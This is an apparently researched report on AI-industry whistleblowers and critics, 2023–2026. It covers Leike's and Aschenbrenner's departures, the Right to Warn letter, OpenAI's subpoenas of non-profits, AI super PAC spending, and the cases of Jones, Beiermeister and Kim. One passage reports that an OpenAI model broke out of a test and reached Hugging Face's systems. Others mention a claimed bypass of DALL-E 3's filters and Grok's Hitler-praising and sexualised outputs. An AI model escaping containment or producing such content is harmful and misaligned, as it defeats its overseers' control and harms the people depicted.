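Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days.

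Sutskever's farewell message was friendly. Leike gave his reasons for leaving in a series of posts on 17 May, the same day as Vox's report. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces much of what he wrote. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He thought far more effort should go into security, monitoring, safety and the effects on society, and was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

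Altman replied that he regretted Leike's departure and that OpenAI still had a lot to do. He and Greg Brockman then said in a joint post that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks so that the world could prepare for them.

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise about computing power more easily than they can measure its safety culture. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* a few days later, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so he had an interest in how the two companies compared, but Kahn's sources support the most specific part of Leike's complaint.

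More people left that summer. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August.

Leike's list included security and monitoring, and both failed in 2026 when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The incident makes his general worry look better founded. But it happened two years after he left, and it doesn't show that more computing power for his team would have prevented it.

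### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) described him as "reportedly fired for leaking information". He gave his own account two months later in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technical secrets or its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. The company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

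He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for more powerful AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material, and that sharing drafts this way was normal at OpenAI. He also claimed the company had told him that the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of only warning him.

In July 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security. The newspaper had just reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. She said the company had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. He had described an incident that came after his memo, so they may have been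 talking about different events.

In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Aschenbrenner's account and stressed that it was only one side. He also listed as a possible grievance against Aschenbrenner that he had declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign.

Both reasons for the dismissal could be true. Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document to outsiders but denies that it contained secrets. If sharing drafts was as common as he says, OpenAI probably would not have dismissed a colleague who had shared a similar document but had never written to the board. OpenAI has published neither the document nor its record of other cases, and outsiders cannot check his claim about what the company told him.

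The earlier warning, if it happened as he describes, is harder to justify than the dismissal. OpenAI's directors were responsible for overseeing the company and would need to know about a security weakness. A company might reasonably want such a memo to go through a manager first, but punishing an employee for telling the board is retaliation. The evidence is mostly his own word, so retaliation is plausible but unproven.

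### The letter of June 2024

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises. Eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees signed it. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said the current employees had withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

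The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
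4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. In response to the letter, its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. It had also just set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, according to The Decoder. Neither the hotline nor the committee gave staff a route to a regulator or an independent expert body, so both fell well short of the second principle. No major company appears to have adopted all four principles as written.

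The letter had critics outside the companies too. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories had given little detail about the dangers they saw. The complaint was fair, since readers could not judge from the letter whether any particular model was unsafe. But most of the signatories were still bound by confidentiality agreements, and the letter was largely a request for permission to say more. They gave some details in interviews. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, told the *Times* that he had not signed up to release things, see what happened and fix them afterwards.

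The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who thinks the internal process has failed may just have lost an argument there, and a company cannot take back confidential information once it is public. The signatories offered to use an adequate internal process first, which limits that risk, but the letter did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and an employee deciding alone could easily be wrong.

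Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, represented the group for free. He had earlier advised Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety. He agreed with the group that AI employees should be free to discuss dangers even when no law has been broken.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI turned to an existing law instead. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The *Washington Post* published the story on 13 July, after Senator Charles Grassley's office gave it a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler.

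The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can be enough to break the rule, without proof that it silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. The law did not help someone whose only concern was that a model was dangerous, but the matter would fall within the SEC's remit if, for example, OpenAI had misled its investors about the danger.

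The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made staff get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, had them waive their right to whistleblower payments, and did not exempt reports to the SEC from its non-disparagement clauses. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

The published exit release only partly supports these allegations. It required former employees to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing confidential information, but it also stated that nothing in it prevented them from giving information to a government agency. That exemption answers much of the complaint about consent, at least for people who signed this version. The release gives more support to the whistleblowers' complaint about money. It allowed employees to take part in government investigations but waived any "monetary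 or other recovery" from claims that an agency brought on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that this meant money from the company and not an award from the SEC, because another paragraph refers to recovery "from OpenAI", but a departing employee with seven days to sign might not have noticed the difference.

The SEC had already acted against similar terms. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements let departing employees file complaints but made them give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI told the *Post* that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not usually confirm or deny investigations, and it appears not to have announced any finding or penalty over the complaint.

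### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. He had helped gather the web data the company used to train GPT-4. In October he told the *New York Times* that he believed OpenAI had broken copyright law by using such data without permission. He also published an essay disputing that this was "fair use", the exception in US law that the company relies on. OpenAI maintains that its training is lawful.

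On 26 November 2024 police found Balaji, who was 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police said they had found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the ruling and commissioned a private autopsy.

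## Subpoenas and political spending against outside critics, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's exit agreements gave it leverage over former employees but not over outside critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure. That August a new political group, partly funded by OpenAI's president, began raising money to oppose politicians who supported state AI laws. Anthropic later funded the other side.

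### What a subpoena can demand

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can subpoena people who are not part of the case if they may hold relevant evidence. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer can issue the subpoena without asking a judge. It can cover emails, text messages and internal papers, and someone who ignores it can be held in contempt of court.

The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the other side then gets nothing more unless a judge orders compliance. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena as too burdensome. Courts may require a stronger justification when the documents are confidential and belong to a non-party. Illman (2025), a federal magistrate judge, applied this test to a request for Microsoft's internal papers in a copyright case against OpenAI. Political groups also have some constitutional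 protection against revealing their supporters and strategy. This protection dates from a 1958 case in which Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) that recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas would have to search their records extensively and pay large legal fees, and that fighting the subpoenas would be just as expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees.

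### What OpenAI asked for

The subpoenas came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he tried to stop the company from becoming for-profit. In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion to buy OpenAI. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". The company then looked for people who might be helping him.

Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had asked in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) to support the part of Musk's request that would block the restructuring. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had not taken part in the lawsuit. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report, and organised an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

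Field names five other recipients: the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Ekō. OpenAI also served personal subpoenas on Johnston, Encode general counsel Nathan Calvin, and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home while he was having dinner.

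Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests in the Encode subpoena. Several concerned links to Musk, including any role he had in founding or funding the group. Three went well beyond him. In these, OpenAI sought the name of every donor to Encode, with dates and amounts, every document about OpenAI's own governance or structure, and all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection that Encode had helped to promote. The legislature was still debating the bill when Calvin received the subpoena.

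OpenAI asked Johnston for his group's funding sources and its papers on OpenAI's governance and investors, but did not ask him about SB 53. According to Fortune (2025), Johnston said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

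The requests also put OpenAI's former staff at risk. Johnston had spoken confidentially with some of them for *The OpenAI Files*. If he had complied in full, the company could have learned who had talked to him, including people the report did not name.

### Kwon's explanation and the replies

Calvin described the subpoena publicly in October 2025, after California's governor signed SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to the group. He also said OpenAI could have settled the question with a narrower request to Encode's office.

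Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the same day. He said that Encode had entered the lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funders, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said that the law firm had used its usual delivery service, which had called Calvin in advance. In a second post he said that other groups, some newly formed, had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised the same questions about funding and coordination. He defended the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 as standard language that lawyers expect to narrow in negotiation.

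Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. Its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty" to fund it.

Kwon also wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. But TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reports that the company's policy staff had lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules. Calvin said OpenAI had also asked the governor to exempt any company that worked with the federal government on evaluations. If so, Kwon's description was misleading at best, since the exemption would have covered OpenAI.

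### What the court allowed

No judge appears to have ruled on whether the non-profits had to comply, but the court did restrict OpenAI's wider search for evidence. In August 2025 a judge who had let the company investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further investigation of the bid, and of any part Meta had played in it, for the time being. That weakened the case for questioning non-profits about either subject, but OpenAI still served a subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October.

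Encode objected and withheld its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached refused, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

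### Litigation or intimidation?

OpenAI had some good reasons to ask questions. It was fighting Musk, a very rich opponent with a competing company, who could have paid others to campaign for him. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015 and had signed its pause letter. Even Mowshowitz, whose commentary is fiercely hostile to OpenAI, did not fault the request about Musk's donations to Encode.

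The demand for everything on SB 53 is much harder to defend. OpenAI could have asked for documents that mentioned both Musk and the bill to find out whether he had influenced Encode's work on it. Its broader request would also have shown how Encode planned to get the bill passed and which legislators it had talked to. Lawyers often ask for too much at first, as Kwon said, but a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer before the request is narrowed. Grimmelmann thought the approach might suit a dispute between two huge companies but was "really oppressive" towards non-profits.

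OpenAI's internal messages about why it chose these groups would be the best evidence of its intent. It would also help to know whether its lawyers offered to drop the broader requests after the groups denied any link to Musk, and whether it subpoenaed groups that had commented on the restructuring without opposing it. OpenAI does not seem to have asked a judge to enforce the Encode subpoena. It may have cared more about serving the subpoena than about getting the documents, but it may also have accepted the denials or run out of time. The requests were excessive and burdensome, but the evidence does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

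### Achiam's dissent

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised the subpoenas on X, writing that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was speaking personally and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He added that OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that people inside sometimes had to say so loudly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

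Achiam kept his job. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Achiam became "chief futurist" and was to study how the world would change in response to AI. OpenAI called the changes a routine reorganisation, Data Phoenix reported.

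In July 2026 he announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident had prompted his decision and that he planned to work on safe AI outside the large laboratories, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among several senior safety and ethics staff who left that year, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

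The end of Achiam's team is weak evidence of retaliation. It came about four months after his post, he received a new senior title, and he does not appear to have accused the company of punishing him. Kwon had also said that staff were free to disagree with OpenAI about regulation. But Achiam, a senior employee, evidently thought a mild public criticism might end his career, which suggests that such assurances had not entirely convinced him.

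### The charge of regulatory capture

Days after Calvin's post, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using safety warnings to get regulation that would hurt its competitors. He wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that a large company could promote rules that it could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Clark had earlier been OpenAI's policy director and had defended its caution over GPT-2.

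Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He said start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei said the company would prefer a national standard to a collection of state laws.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, because Anthropic was asking for rules that would bind it and spare most start-ups. But the threshold doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic already published much of what the law required, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had published little. Customers may also prefer a company with a reputation for caution.

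Sacks's charge doesn't fit critics with nothing to sell very well, although they have some financial ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. As with GPT-2, a commercial interest doesn't settle whether a warning is true. One test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it supports rules that burden it more than its rivals.

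### The campaign against Alex Bores

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future, the largest on the AI industry's side, started in August 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of varying state laws. Zac Moffatt, its co-strategist, described the candidates it favours as "pro-innovation" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

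The group said its network had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the group's main committee reported only $50.3 million of that directly to the Federal Election Commission. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network's non-profit arm can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*, Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September 2026.

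Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the most capable AI models. The group spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

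Public First Action, on the other side, funds a network of super PACs that support stricter rules. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). In March 2026, the group gave Transformer a poll for *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* that showed Bores one point ahead of Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, after $1.95 million of attack ads.

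Lasher won the June primary by 39.1% to 35.0%. Leading the Future's money probably did not decide the result, because Bores's supporters outspent it. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* counts $19.26 million from groups with ties to Anthropic, while other reports put Public First's share at $15 million. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, so a supporter of AI regulation still won. Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as a simple victory for industry money.

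### The November 2026 midterms

Both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. An analysis by *The Intercept*, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published just after the November vote.

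| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It did badly in some of the harder races. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a state her party normally wins easily. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores as calling an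 alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". But Democrats did well across the country that year, so these results don't show how much AI mattered as an issue.

Spending against a politician because of a law he wrote is lawful, and both sides did it openly enough for journalists to count most of the money. If Leading the Future's campaign for a national framework counts as ordinary politics, so does Anthropic's for stricter rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files* with Johnston, claimed that Leading the Future went further and tried to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. Evidence that legislators were privately warned they would face a well-funded opponent if they voted for a particular bill would support her claim, especially if some then changed their votes. No such evidence seems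 to have become public.

The visible signs since the election suggest there was no general retreat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members. However, that count would miss any state legislator who quietly decided not to introduce a bill. Leading the Future has also said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

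## Employees who objected to products: Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI

Between 2023 and early 2026, employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI objected to products their employers were selling or preparing to launch. People can check many complaints of this kind by using the product, which they cannot do with a forecast. Microsoft told its employee to delete a public letter. OpenAI dismissed an executive for a reason she denies, and xAI dismissed an engineer without publicly explaining why.

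### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent about three months testing Copilot Designer, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. It ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which is an image model, not an LLM. But Microsoft sold it under the same Copilot name as its chatbot, and Jones had to use the company's general channels for reporting AI risks, so his case shows how those channels worked.

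In early December 2023 Jones found what he believed was a way around DALL-E 3's filters. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board, newly formed after the fight over Sam Altman, to suspend the model. Jones (2024) writes in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* that his manager told him the legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email its reasons. By his account, he deleted it and repeatedly asked for the reasons, but never received them.

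Companies often ask people to keep a security flaw private until it is fixed, and the letter said this one had not been. But the letter did not explain how to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft and OpenAI told the news site GeekWire in January 2024 that Jones's technique did not get past their safety systems. If they were right, the letter contained little an attacker could use, which weakens the security argument for deleting it. Microsoft may instead have objected to an employee publicly attacking its partner's product.

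His later complaint, that harmless requests could produce harmful pictures, was easier to check. When he entered only "car accident", one picture showed a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. He could generate as many images as he wanted of teenagers playing with assault rifles, though he acknowledged that the product was fairly good at blocking blood and widespread gun violence. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies and sexualized women next to car crashes* reports that CNBC produced similar images. OpenAI had also disclosed that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes added suggestive content to innocent requests, especially in images of women. Jones sent Microsoft's board more than 200 examples, which show that the fault existed but not how common it was, because he didn't say in his letters how many pictures he had generated to find them.

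Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of these problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Microsoft could therefore probably have made its own product safer without waiting for a new model. The comparison also weakens the case for his earlier demand that OpenAI withdraw DALL-E 3.

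Jones says he first asked Microsoft to take Copilot Designer down. When it refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but it did neither. Reports to the Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that five employees read, and he received no tracking number. A senior manager for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward them complaints about the product. On 14 February 2024 he made his case in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. He had already written to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asking the FTC to help inform parents and teachers about the risks.

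Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but appears not to have announced any action. Shortly before the letters, Microsoft had strengthened Designer's safeguards to block pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Two days after the letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun blocking several of the prompts CNBC had asked about, including "pro choice", but that "automobile accident" still produced women in revealing clothes. The timing suggests that publicity achieved more in two days than Jones's internal reports had in three months, although some of these changes may already have been under way.

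Microsoft does not seem to have dismissed or disciplined him, so the order to delete the letter is better described as a restriction on publication than as retaliation, though it might discourage other employees from speaking. His account is more troubling as evidence that the reporting system failed to get complaints to the people in charge of the product. The later, favourable assessment of Microsoft's written policies could not have detected this failure.

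### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to let "verified adults" have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature that became known as "adult mode". Altman had announced the plan in October 2025, according to *The American Bazaar*. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that Beiermeister had been dismissed. It said she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. She also thought the company's protections against child-exploitation content were too weak.

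Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI praised her work and said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised.

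The timing is somewhat suspicious. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, which would fall within the 90-day presumption that Ganz and Koch propose. But a colleague's complaint, if well founded, could have justified the dismissal by itself. An employer has to take such a complaint seriously, and US law protects the person who makes it in good faith.

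OpenAI's stated reason does not appear to have changed. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings. The case for retaliation would be much weaker if the investigation began before Beiermeister objected to adult mode, and stronger if it began soon afterwards at the request of someone she had argued with. OpenAI has a legitimate privacy reason not to publish these details, but a company with a weak case for the dismissal would also have reason to withhold them. Retaliation is possible, but the public evidence doesn't favour either account.

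Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself deters others at the company, because almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. That is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly.

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company does not seem to have launched it since, so nobody can test whether teenagers would have got past the age checks. The decision makes her objections look reasonable, although companies also drop features for commercial reasons. It does not show why she lost her job.

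### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI is much better documented, though nearly all the detail comes from his side. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), the complaint by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, consists of allegations that no court has tested.

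Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software for collecting training data and testing its chatbot, Grok. In December 2024 the company promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its founders. He says he then raised concerns repeatedly, including with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.

| Date | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
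| January 2025 | Grok might give usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; similar concerns with Ba |
| June 2025 onwards | Grok was politically biased and treated racial groups differently | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger biological-risk tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | A research team leader |
| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination by the model | Legal department, model and safety staff; Ba received a copy |
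| 12 September 2025 | An update on the safety project | Musk |

According to the complaint, Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". It also alleges that he misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by European Union rules, until Musk intervened.

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out", and proposed that they go their "separate ways". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call and then dismissed him. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal. He also says he wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

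xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story appears as The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Neither appears to have answered the allegations publicly since, and there is no sign of a ruling. A later summary of the case, BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, ends its timeline with the filing. Ba had already left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*.

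If the complaint is accurate, Kim has a fairly strong case. Ba knew about the warnings and dismissed Kim three days after Kim had briefed Musk, just before a presentation that might have embarrassed Ba. Kim says that Musk complained in the same briefing that Ba could not name any measure xAI used to evaluate its models. If Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal, that would also suggest a pretext, but Kim has described those changes only second-hand. He alleges in the complaint's introduction that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" at the meeting, but doesn't specify any of them in the detailed account.

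However, Ba had tolerated nine months of warnings, which weakens the evidence from timing. Kim could reply that a presentation to the company's leaders threatened Ba more than another private argument would have. xAI might also say that Kim's final reports were part of his job, because he had moved to the safety team full-time in July. xAI would find it harder to dismiss his earlier complaints on that ground, because he made them while running research tools.

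Kim's main witness, Hendrycks, founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president about a week before he sued. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, when bad publicity was likely to hurt most. His public farewell in October 2025, quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, opened with "September was my last month at xAI!" and praise for the systems his team had built. None of this disproves his account, since people often leave politely to protect their prospects, but a court would want corroboration from someone without an interest in the case.

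Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. A dismissed employee can lose shares they would have earned by staying, even if the company leaves their vested equity alone. Kim doesn't say in the complaint how much he lost.

### Grok's failures and what Kim had warned about

On 8 July 2025, while Kim still worked at xAI, Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim's lawyers say the real cause was clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model, and they present the episode as proof that he was right. Kim had warned Ba about racial bias, but by his own account the episode resulted from a bad attempt to fix a bias, so it supports his call for better testing more than his specific findings.

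A larger scandal began around the end of 2025, more than three months after his dismissal. People used Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes minors, to show them in bikinis, underwear or degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated the number of sexualised images at about 3 million, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, which did not address the complaints about children in underwear. In January 2026 xAI said it had added measures to block sexualised images of real people.

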